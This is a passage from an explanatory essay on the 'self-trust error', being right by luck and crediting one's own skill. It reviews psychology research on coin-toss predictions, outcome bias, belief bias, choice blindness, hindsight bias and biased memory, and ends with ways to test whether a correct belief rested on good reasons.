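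They still call the replication a success, partly because, they say, the groups differed on the same three questions in both studies. But they also report that the original study found no difference on one of the three, the question about distraction. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, also records the attempt as successful, and lists a second experiment by the same team in which early winners again rated their ability higher. The effect is probably real, but it seems to be about half as large as the average in four earlier studies, which tested only 312 people in total.

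### When the luck is real

In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, Roberts, Hastie and Todorov (2025) varied the amount of success without deceiving anyone. They asked people to call five tosses of a fair coin. Out of 1,000 people, about 30 will get all five right by luck and about 30 will get all five wrong, so with enough participants, people are randomly assigned to every level of success. More than 12,000 people took part in five experiments, and about 8,000 of them called tosses. In two experiments, people tossed a real quarter themselves, and in the other three they clicked on a virtual one.

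The researchers then asked how many of another 20 tosses each person would call correctly. The right answer is 10, whatever happened before. But each extra hit raised people's answers by between 0.67 and 1.20, depending on the experiment, so two people who were three hits apart would typically differ by two to nearly four in what they expected. This is still much less than they would have differed if they had simply projected their record forward. Each extra hit in five tosses would then have added four to the forecast for 20, and each extra hit in ten tosses would have added two. (In three of the experiments, people had called ten tosses by the time they answered.)

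On average, lucky people did not make the opposite mistake of thinking their luck was due to run out. They also rated their ability to predict tosses more highly and, in four of the five experiments, gave more of the credit to skill. In one experiment, Roberts and colleagues asked people to write advice on calling coin tosses. The more tosses people had called correctly, the more confident they were that a stranger who followed their advice would do well.

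Knowing about probability helped only a little. Participants in three of the experiments took a short test on the subject, and the most knowledgeable still expected 0.5 to 0.6 more correct calls for each extra hit. Paying people for their hits made no difference.

Luck also led people to take slightly more risk with money. In three experiments, people chose a minimum number of correct calls to aim for in the next five tosses. Aiming for none guaranteed 25 cents, and the prize doubled with each step up to $8 for all five, but anyone who missed their target got nothing. Aiming for three has the highest average payoff, since it pays $2 half the time. Each correct call in the first five tosses raised people's targets by 0.10 to 0.17, so someone who had called all five correctly aimed less than one step higher than someone who had missed them all.

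This may not all be about ability. In the last experiment, some people made no predictions and were simply paid for heads. For each head they saw, they expected 0.87 more heads in the next 20 tosses, which is about what lucky callers expected of their own calls. Part of the effect therefore seems to be a general habit of expecting more of the same. But the people who had made predictions became more confident that they could predict the coin, while those who had only watched it did not.

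Luck had less effect on people who called the same side every time than on those who switched between heads and tails. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people who switch can more easily see a connection between their calls and the results. For example, someone who switches to tails just before tails comes up can be proud of that decision.

### Why the unlucky were further from the truth

Lucky people did not become badly overconfident. Those who had made unusually many correct calls often expected to get only slightly more than 10 out of 20 right, while the expectations of those who had made unusually few were further below 10. Roberts and colleagues conclude that failure affected people's judgments more than success did.

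The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that people were generally modest about their ability to call coins. Expectations rose almost in a straight line with the number of hits, so one more hit made about as much difference to lucky people as to unlucky ones. Suppose people with average luck expected 9 correct calls out of 20, when chance would give 10, and each hit above or below the average moved their expectation by one. Someone two hits above average would then expect 11, one too many, and someone two hits below would expect 7, three too few. Luck would have moved both by the same amount, but the unlucky person would be further from the truth. Since nobody stated their expectations before the first toss, it is hard to tell this general modesty from a stronger effect of failure.

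Suspicion may also explain part of the gap between lucky and unlucky people. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the virtual coin is programmed to make them lose every time. After five misses in a row, Bayes' rule puts that chance at 24%, and they should expect only about 7.6 hits in the next 20. Few people would suspect a program of being rigged in their favour. In line with this, the gap was wider with virtual coins, and very unlucky people were more likely than very lucky ones to doubt that the results were random. But a smaller gap remained when people tossed a real coin, so suspicion cannot explain all of it.

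Alternatively, people may be applying a sensible habit to a task where it doesn't fit. A failure is often stronger evidence against a method than a success is for it, so giving failures more weight is often right. With a coin toss, however, neither a success nor a failure is evidence about the method.

A lucky person who expects 11 correct calls instead of 10 is unlikely to come to much harm. But the self-trust error is raising the estimate because of luck, and people can do that without becoming overconfident. Someone who would have said 8 before a lucky run and says 10 afterwards now has the right answer, but only because they mistook luck for skill. Roberts and colleagues make a similar point about people with average luck, whose forecasts look sensible. These people may have been influenced by their results as much as anyone else, but their results happened to suggest the right number.

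Unlucky people risk giving up on a method that works. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time will get at least six forecasts wrong in about one of every six sets of ten. If she abandons her method when this happens, she will not keep it for long.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People also judge others by their luck. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision by how it turned out when one could judge it by what was known beforehand. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments that tested students for this bias. In the first, 20 students read about several medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead.

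The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time, the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time, and the two equally the rest of the time. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account, seven said no, although those seven had done so too.

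Physicians might know more than a short description reveals, so another experiment used gambles with stated odds. A man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30, with higher numbers for better decisions. When he gambled, they rated the decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated it at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, even though he got the same amount either way.

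The fourth experiment bears most directly on ability, because students predicted how competent each physician would be in future. The instructions ruled out the obvious reasons for using the outcome. The physician did not perform the operation or choose who did, and knew nothing that the students did not. Even so, students rated physicians about three points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the outcome was good. The effect was small, and the outcome made no difference in 62% of the pairs. A few students defended using the outcome by treating luck as a trait. One wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

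In the last experiment, Baron and Hershey paired the better decision with the worse outcome. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing card decks for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. In one version, the classmate first chose a "mystery deck" with an unknown mixture of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck, which was half red. Switching made sense if the first card was black, because that suggests the mystery deck was less than half red. If the first card was red, the classmate should have stayed. So the classmate who lost both times had chosen better than the one who won both times. But of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 less.

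Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory, as some students in the original study said they had done. The outcome affected ratings more than it had in that study. On the same scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. When the patient made the decision himself, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90.

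Most of these people saw nothing wrong with taking the outcome into account. Only 44 said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated the successful decision 0.75 higher. In 1988, nearly all of the few students Baron and Hershey asked after the first experiment said that it should not count. The newer result suggests that outcome bias is often a considered opinion rather than a slip that people would correct if someone pointed it out. Some people may also have taken "correct" to mean that the decision worked out.

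### When outcomes are fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be relevant to judging a decision, because the judge often does not know what the decision-maker knew. If a space shuttle explodes, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody made a bad decision and to hold an inquiry that nobody would hold after a safe landing. People can also learn from outcomes about odds they will face again, if they do not already know those odds. For example, you can learn something about a deck of unknown composition by drawing a red card from it, but not about an ordinary deck. A judgment is biased when the judge already has all the information the decision-maker had and still lets the outcome affect the verdict.

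People judging their own decisions usually know what they knew at the time, so they have less reason than an outsider to treat the outcome as a clue to hidden information. But they may have misread the information they had. Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their cases, which left little room for misreading. Bronfman's basketball fan had no stated odds, so a surprising result was some reason to suspect a misreading. People can therefore learn more from outcomes about how well they weigh evidence than about how well they choose between gambles with known odds.

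Baron and Hershey say that their 1988 experiments did not investigate whether people show outcome bias towards themselves, although Aiyer and colleagues describe the experiments as covering people's own decisions as well as other people's. Baron and Hershey expected that people who do judge themselves by results would become smug when they succeeded and blame themselves when they failed.

### Coaches, analysts and lottery shops

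Professionals whose jobs depend on good judgment also react differently to narrow wins and narrow losses. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), which found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the game was so close that the result was weak evidence about the strategy. A team that wins by one point has usually played about as well as one that loses by one point. A coach who narrowly wins with a bad strategy is therefore more likely to keep using it, and may miss the chance to discover that it is bad. The study shows what coaches did, not what they believed, and some may have changed their strategy after a loss because owners and fans expected them to.

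Hilary and Menzly (2006), in *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, studied financial analysts who had predicted company earnings more accurately than the median analyst over the previous four quarters. These analysts' next forecasts tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus. If their earlier success was partly luck, their accuracy would be likely to fall back towards the average, but this would not explain why they moved away from the consensus. Hilary and Menzly think the analysts had become overconfident. A good year may also have made their jobs safer, so that they felt freer to take risks.

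Roberts and colleagues mention several studies in which people bet on someone else's luck. Shops that have sold a winning lottery ticket go on to sell more tickets, and people will pay to see the coin-toss predictions of someone who has recently been right. But a lucky shop's customers may simply think that a lucky place stays lucky, without believing that the shopkeeper has any ability.

Homeowners whose houses escape a natural disaster by luck are less inclined to take precautions afterwards than neighbours whose houses were damaged. Perhaps the lucky owners conclude that they were right not to worry.

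### The answer key

In 2011, Zoë Chance, Michael Norton, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely published experiments in which people seemed to give themselves credit for success they had achieved by cheating. Undorf, Mah and colleagues describe the procedure in *People who cheat on tests accurately predict their performance on future tests*. University students took a ten-question general-knowledge test. Half of them had the answers at the bottom of the page, with instructions to use them only for marking. This half scored higher, so some of them had evidently looked at the answers. All the students then examined a second test, which had no answer key, and predicted their scores. Those who had been given the answers to the first test predicted higher scores than the others but did no better.

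If this is right, people can take a borrowed answer as a sign of their own ability even when they know where it came from. But there are concerns about the data of two of the study's authors, Gino and Ariely. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* discusses allegations of data fraud against Gino. In 2021, a journal retracted a different paper, on honesty, by Gino, Ariely and three colleagues because of problems with its data. Gino and Ariely have both denied fabricating data.

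The Many Co-Authors project asked Gino's collaborators how they had obtained the data for their joint papers. It lists her as involved in collecting the data for three of the four studies in the 2011 paper. The project does not vet the answers it publishes, and her involvement does not show that anything is wrong with those studies. In a 2015 follow-up, the same four authors found that people overpredicted their scores on the next two tests but not on the one after that. Her three co-authors say she did not collect the data for the follow-up.

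The best reason for doubt comes from the independent experiments by Undorf and colleagues. In three of these, people predicted their scores on whole tests, as in the original. In the first, 90 people online used the answers when they had them but then predicted their later scores accurately. In the second, 88 students in classrooms answered the original questions and marked their own tests, and they did overpredict their scores on the next test. The third was the largest, with 214 students and easier questions, and found no overprediction. Together, the results were about 33 times as probable if people do not overpredict after cheating as if they do. When people instead estimated their chances on each question separately, the results were about 125 times as probable if people do not overpredict.

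In the largest experiment, however, everyone had the answers to the first and third tests, so there was no comparison group of students who never had an answer key. The students mostly predicted lower scores than they got. If students normally underestimate themselves even more on such questions, cheating could have raised their predictions without making them too high. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that cheating reliably makes people overconfident, but weaker evidence that it has no effect on their confidence.

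### From coins to arguments

None of these experiments gave people a bad argument that led them to a true conclusion and then measured how much they trusted the argument. The coin experiments come closest to isolating the error, because correct calls should not change people's trust in themselves at all, but calling a coin involves no reasoning. The analysts did reason about evidence, but some of their success was presumably due to skill, so some extra confidence was justified, and it is hard to say how much.

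The effect of luck could be larger for reasoning than for coins. Almost everyone knows that a coin lands heads half the time, so their expectations stay close to 10 out of 20. Hardly anyone knows how often their hunches about colleagues or elections are right, so a lucky success can raise their expectations more easily. But the effect could also be smaller, since most people have had years of mixed results with their own judgment, and one more success might not change their opinion of it. The answer-key experiments somewhat support the second possibility, because most participants predicted their later scores sensibly when they had a clear idea of what they knew.

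A better test could use the trick of striking out matching digits in a fraction. Suppose a pupil is undecided about whether the trick always works, tries it on a fraction picked at random and gets the right answer. She should become very confident in it, because an unsound trick that works on only four fractions in 360 would almost certainly have failed. But suppose her teacher first tells her that he has picked a fraction on which the trick gives the right answer, whether or not it is sound. Getting 1/4 from 16/64 is then no evidence about whether the trick works on other fractions. If pupils who had been told this still trusted the trick more after seeing it work, they would be making the self-trust error about a piece of reasoning, and the experimenter would not have had to deceive them.

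## Why is the mistake hard to notice in yourself?

A person who is right by luck has several chances to find out, but experiments suggest that people often miss them. She could see that her argument is weak when she first accepts it, or realise what really persuaded her when somebody asks for her reasons. Once she knows the outcome, she could ask whether she had good grounds to expect it, and later she could check how often the same method has failed.

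### When the conclusion looks right

Many people accept the argument that all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. With "tulips" in place of "flowers", the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that all roses are tulips. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) uses the roses and flowers argument to show how a believable conclusion can make bad reasoning look good.

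Psychologists call this tendency *belief bias*. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, tested it in three widely copied experiments. They gave students arguments with two premises and asked whether the conclusion had to be true if the premises were. In half of the arguments it did. One of the invalid arguments was: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. That conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which could both be true even if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

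The table gives the share of arguments that students accepted as valid.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 students | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 64 students | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 32 students | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the smallest experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the argument was valid. The 32 students in the last row had stricter instructions, which told them twice to say yes if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. They still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

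Finding an argument convincing is weaker evidence that it is valid when a person already believes the conclusion. In the experiment with 64 students, half of the arguments were valid. Of the arguments students accepted, 83% were valid when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 57% were when it was believable, not much better than the 50% expected from accepting arguments at random.

Evans and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud and found little evidence that people check only the arguments whose conclusions they doubt. After mentioning the conclusion, students went back to the premises 31% of the time when it was unbelievable and 27% when it was believable. Students who worked forwards from the premises did better, but even they accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Some students may have thought that a conclusion follows if the premises merely allow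 it to be true.

Later researchers disagreed about whether believable conclusions make people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones or just more willing to accept both. Suppose that valid arguments seem one standard deviation more convincing than invalid ones on average, and that people accept any argument above some threshold. With a strict threshold, they might accept 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones. If they lower the threshold by 1.5 standard deviations for believable conclusions, they will accept 93% and 69%. The gap shrinks from 34 points to 24, even though people can tell the two kinds apart as well as before.

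Chad Dubé and his colleagues argued that belief bias works this way. Trippas and colleagues, including Dubé, then pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, overall, people were equally good at telling valid from invalid arguments whether or not the conclusions were believable, with a Bayes factor of about 7 in favour of no difference. The percentages from 1983 do suggest better discrimination for unbelievable conclusions, even on this measure, but they come from only 120 students. On either account, people accept more invalid arguments when they believe the conclusions.

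Nobody in these experiments had much at stake in whether addictive things are cigarettes. People can therefore accept a bad argument for a true conclusion even when they have no wish to believe the conclusion.

### Giving reasons

Someone who came to a belief for bad reasons can often give good ones, and may sincerely think that the good ones persuaded her. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, reported several studies in which people seemed not to know what had influenced them. In one, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

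In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. One pair was "ocean" and "moon", which Nisbett and Wilson hoped would make students think of Tide when they later had to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. Those statements may well have been true, but they can't explain why students who had memorised the words named Tide more often than those who had not.

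Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which people credited a success to the wrong cause. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold both at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Some of them had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. They all said that the useless hint had helped them and that the swinging cord had not. If they had then looked for similar hints in other problems, they would have been relying on something that had never worked.

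These studies don't measure how often people are wrong about their reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be, though they admit that they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an influence. *Telling Just What We Know*, a philosophical article from 2025, argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misunderstand what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper might be right that the last pair seemed the best, for instance, without knowing that its position made it seem so. But anyone deciding whether to trust her judgment of stockings needs to know about the effect of position.

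Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% when counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed. When they missed the swap, their explanations were as confident and detailed as the ones they gave for their real choices, and some people praised features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised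 version in Singapore, in which people noticed 17% of the swaps at once.

The effect seems to extend to opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, then had them read some of their answers aloud and explain them. A hidden paper slip had reversed two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden from large-scale monitoring of e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. People corrected just under half of the reversed answers, and 69% of participants failed to correct at least one. They often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice the changes.

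But people can notice a false answer and still let it pass. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer with 41 people and colour photographs, and swapped the pictures in eight of the 30 trials. People mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time and, after the trick was explained, picked out 83% of the rest. Their pupils had also widened during the unreported swaps, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for them.

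Grassi and colleagues conclude that people in these experiments are much less blind than they appear. That is convincing for the colour photographs, but less so for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people saw black-and-white faces and later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Swaps were also easier to notice than in the original study, since there were more of them and each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before anyone had to speak. Hall and colleagues had already considered whether people noticed and kept quiet. They thought it unlikely, because people seemed genuinely surprised when they learned of the trick and could simply have said that they had ticked the wrong box.

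Whichever side is right, people in these experiments easily gave reasons for an answer that was not theirs. So if a person can easily defend a belief, that is poor evidence that she holds it for the reasons she gives.

### When introspection works

People are much better at saying how much weight they gave to things they knew they were considering. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices, each between two rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers worked out from the choices how much each feature had mattered, then compared this with what people said. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. In a similar study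 about films, the average correlation was 0.57.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people had worked out their preferences by watching what they chose, as an outsider could. They showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for accuracy. The strangers' correlations were lower than the people's own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people seem to have some knowledge of their own choices that others lack.

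These results are compatible with those of Nisbett and Wilson. Morris and colleagues told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose, and later gave them a list of the features that could have mattered. The shoppers were given no list that included how far to the right the stockings were, and when an interviewer suggested that this had mattered, they thought the idea was absurd. Likewise, a juror may be able to say whether she gave more weight to the fingerprints or to the witness, but not realize that the defendant's face determined her verdict.

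People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate. A person who feels sure she knows why she believes something can't tell from that feeling whether she is right.

### After the outcome

When people learn that something has happened, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in the early nineteenth century. Some read no ending, while others read one of four possible endings, which Fischhoff presented as the real one. People who read no ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those who read that the British won said it had been about 57% likely. In another experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as though they didn't know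 the ending, but it still influenced them.

This *hindsight bias* is one of the better-established findings in psychology. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Some of it may be rational, as Hedden argues, but misremembering your own predictions is still a mistake. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When the students later tried to recall their estimates for events they thought had happened, they tended to remember them as higher than they were.

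Hindsight bias can make a lucky guess look like a reasonable forecast. After her dry picnic, the optimist may remember details of the morning sky as signs of a fine day, though they would have meant nothing to her if it had rained.

People also tend to credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on circumstances. Amy Mezulis and colleagues pooled 266 studies of this tendency in 2004 and found a large average effect, nearly one standard deviation, though it was much smaller in people with depression. Dale Miller and Michael Ross had pointed out in 1975 that such explanations need not be self-flattery, because people usually expect to succeed and it is sensible to look for an unusual cause when they unexpectedly fail.

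That may excuse blaming bad luck for any one failure, but making a habit of it prevents people from learning. Suppose again that a good method is right 80% of the time and a poor one 50%, and that a woman starts out 50% confident that hers is good. Her method is poor, and in 20 tries it succeeds ten times and fails ten times. She should now be about 1% confident that it is good. But if she counts each success as evidence and puts each failure down to bad luck, she will be 99% confident, even though she acknowledges every failure.

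Experts do this too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to predict political events in the late 1980s and 1990s, then went back to them once the outcomes were known. Many of those who had been wrong said they had nearly been right. Some had expected the Communist Party to stay in power in the Soviet Union, and pointed out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded. Others had expected Canada to break up, and in 1995 Quebec rejected independence by only 50.6% to 49.4%. Experts also said that their timing was off, that something unforeseeable had intervened, or that they had made the safer mistake.

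Any of these excuses may be true, and a forecaster who gave Quebec's independence a 50% chance has little to apologise for. But the experts who had been right were less inclined to accept such arguments, even though the same arguments imply that they were nearly wrong. Anyone who predicted the fall of the Soviet Communist Party could have reflected that a better-organised coup might have proved her wrong. Suppose an expert makes ten forecasts, five of which come true, and that two of the successes and two of the failures were very close. If she counts the close failures as successes but leaves the close successes alone, she will score seven out of ten, rather than the five she would score by treating both alike.

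### Remembering the successes

Even people who judge each outcome fairly may forget some of them. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, Walters and Fernbach (2021) asked investors to recall their most important recent trades and then look up the results. The investors remembered higher returns than they had achieved, and were more likely to recall gains than losses. Those whose memories were more positively biased also tended to be more overconfident and to trade more often. According to The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky*, about 900 investors took part in three studies, 401 of them in the first.

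A correlation like this doesn't show that bad memory causes overconfidence, since confident people might remember their trades more favorably. The last of the three studies is better evidence. INSEAD Knowledge's *Why investors' memories may be bad for their wealth* reports that half of the investors looked up their past results before investing a $500 stake, and half relied on memory. Those who looked up their results made fewer trades and invested less of the money, though some of their overconfidence remained.

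Forgetting and misremembering can together make an ordinary record look good. Suppose an investor makes 40 trades, and 20 gain money and 20 lose it. If he remembers 80% of the gains and 60% of the losses, he recalls 16 gains and 12 losses, a success rate of 57%. If he also remembers 3 of those 12 losses as gains, the rate rises to 68%.

In the experiments behind *Investor Memory* (2021), people who had chosen an investment themselves remembered its good results too often and its bad ones too seldom. They also became too optimistic and reinvested even when this lowered their expected return. People who had only watched the results, or whose investment somebody else had chosen, did not show this memory bias, as they would have if gains were simply more memorable than losses. This suggests that people remember results in a way that protects their opinion of their own choices in particular.

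Regular feedback doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The economists David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets studied store managers whose company ranked them every quarter and paid them accordingly. The managers still predicted better results than they achieved and remembered their past results as better than they were. Those whose memories were too favourable tended to make the most overconfident predictions. This was a fairly kind learning environment in Hogarth's terms, but people need to remember good feedback accurately to learn from it.

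### Other people's mistakes

Learning about these biases may not help much, because people think they apply mainly to others. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several biases to participants, including the habit of taking credit for success and avoiding blame for failure. Participants rated themselves less prone to these biases than the average American. In another study, most students rated themselves above average on various good qualities. The researchers then explained that people usually overrate themselves this way and asked the students to reconsider. Of those who had rated themselves above average, about three in four said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

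Pronin calls this the *bias blind spot*. Some people really are less biased than average, so any one of these people could have been right, but they can't all have been. Later experiments by Pronin and Matthew Kugler suggest that this happens because people judge others' bias by their actions but look for their own bias in their thoughts. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right could have searched their thoughts without finding any preference for the right.

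People who are good at finding fault with others' views may overestimate their own. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, describes making this mistake in *"Other people are wrong" vs "I am right"*. He used to think that most people were badly wrong about several topics, including animal farming, economic policy and the risks of artificial intelligence. He still thinks they were wrong, but he now considers many of his own opinions on those topics to have been confused, and says that his arguments against other people were much better than his actual beliefs.

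When a question has several possible answers, ruling one out does little to show which of the others is right. Suppose there are five possible views, all equally likely, and a critic correctly shows that the most popular one is false. The chance that the critic's own view is right rises from 20% to 25%. With only two possible views, it would rise from 50% to 100%. People who argue with one opponent at a time can easily feel that there are only two views. One of Shlegeris's readers made a similar mistake at poker. He could see other players' errors and assumed he could win their money, but found that he first needed a week of training.

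In one of the post's examples, Shlegeris had heard many arguments for calling the police on bicycle thieves and thought most of them were stupid. He still does, but he now thinks tolerating theft is very costly, partly because everyone then has to buy locks. The people he argued with had reached a sensible conclusion that they couldn't defend, and he had taken their bad arguments as a sign that the conclusion was wrong. He also recalls doing some unusual things that turned out to be bad ideas, after looking for the best arguments against them and finding only bad ones.

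Shlegeris still trusts his sense of when other people's arguments are poor. He says he can't think of an argument that he first found really stupid but that later convinced him or most of the people whose judgment he respects. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who wrongly dismissed good arguments, never returned to them, and chose friends who dismissed them too could say the same. Shlegeris does keep a list of arguments that seem implausible to him but reasonable to people he respects, and he asks readers to send him cases where he did worse than he remembers.

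## How can you tell whether you were right for the right reasons?

The first step is to write down a prediction, your confidence in it and your reasons for it before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a woman writes in January that a minister will resign by the summer because his party is turning against him over the budget. In May he resigns because he is ill. She can see from her note that she was right about the resignation but wrong about the reason. Without the note, hindsight bias might lead her to misremember his health as one of her reasons.

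Her reason has to be specific enough to turn out false. "He is in trouble" would fit an illness as well as a row about the budget. She should also write down what will count as a resignation, or she will decide that later, when she knows which answer suits her.

Writing down your reason for a belief stops you from changing your story later, but the reason you write down may not be the real one, because people are often mistaken about what persuaded them. For example, someone might cite the budget to explain her belief about a minister, when in fact she just dislikes the minister and the budget sounded like a better reason.

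### Scoring each step

The next test is to split the prediction into the steps it depends on and score each one. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, a fencer predicts that he will win a bout by scoring 15 touches before his opponent does. He loses the first 14 touches, then wins because the referee disqualifies the opponent for violence. In a second version, the fencer scores the first 14 touches, then the opponent throws his mask across the hall and is disqualified.

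The post would give neither prediction credit as it stands, and recommends replacing each with two: "I will score more points than my opponent" and "I will win the bout." The fencer is then wrong about the points but right about the result in the first bout, and right about both in the second.

Several commenters object that a prediction that the fencer will win is true however the fencer wins. Anyone who bet on the fencer has won, and a sensible bettor would have allowed for disqualifications in the odds. But another commenter says he would collect his winnings after the first bout and still feel that he had backed the wrong athlete.

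Both reactions are reasonable, because the prediction was true and the belief behind it was probably false. Suppose the fencer is either strong and wins 60% of touches against this opponent, or weak and wins 40%. A strong fencer would win about 86% of full bouts and a weak one about 14%, so someone who hears only that the fencer won should multiply the odds that the fencer is strong by about 6. But a weak fencer is about 290 times as likely as a strong one to lose 14 touches in a row, so someone who watched the first bout should become much more confident that the fencer is weak, assuming that disqualifications have nothing to do with skill.

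The same figures are evidence against the post's verdict on the second bout. Fourteen touches in a row are much better evidence of strength than an ordinary win, and it would be odd to ignore them just because the opponent lost his temper before the fifteenth.

Splitting a prediction also shows how much of your confidence depended on it coming true in the way you expected. Another commenter does this for Gettier's case of the job and the ten coins. Suppose Smith is 90% sure that the other candidate will get the job and 90% sure that this candidate has ten coins, so there is an 81% chance that both are true. There is also a 10% chance that someone else gets the job, and perhaps a 50% chance that this person has ten coins, which adds 5%. Smith should therefore be 86% confident that whoever gets the job has ten coins. Smith turns out to be right, but only because someone else with ten coins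 got the job, a possibility that contributed just 5 of those 86 percentage points.

Scoring the steps can also expose mistakes that cancel out. Suppose a café owner expects an ordinary Saturday's takings because rain will keep some customers away and a street festival will bring others in. The day is dry and the organisers call off the festival, so both predictions are wrong, but the errors offset each other and the takings are ordinary, as he expected.

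This test works only for steps that somebody can check. The woman may never learn whether the minister's colleagues were plotting against him. A step can also be true by luck. She would then have to split it into smaller steps, and at some point she will run out of things she can observe.

### If the evidence had pointed the other way

Another test is whether you would have held the same belief if the evidence had pointed the other way. If so, the evidence had no influence on the belief, however good it was. The optimist with the picnic would have expected a dry day whatever the sky looked like. Miss Not, the juror who convicted a man because he looked suspicious, would have convicted him even if the case against him had been weaker.

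When you ask whether you would have kept a belief if the evidence had been different, the question should cover all of the evidence. A doctor with five test results pointing to the same disease could reasonably have kept her diagnosis if one of them had come out differently. She should worry only if she would have kept it with all five reversed.

This test is good at detecting wishes and prejudices but poor at detecting bad rules. A pupil who simplifies fractions by striking out matching digits would have given a different answer for a different fraction. The pupil's belief therefore passes the test, because it depends on the evidence, even though it does so in the wrong way.

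People may also answer the question wrongly, since they have to imagine how they would have reacted. But asking it can still help by making them look at the evidence again. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students who supported or opposed capital punishment read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students tended to be more impressed by the study that agreed with them, and telling them to be unbiased did not help. They were less biased when told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. Psychologists call this strategy "consider the opposite".

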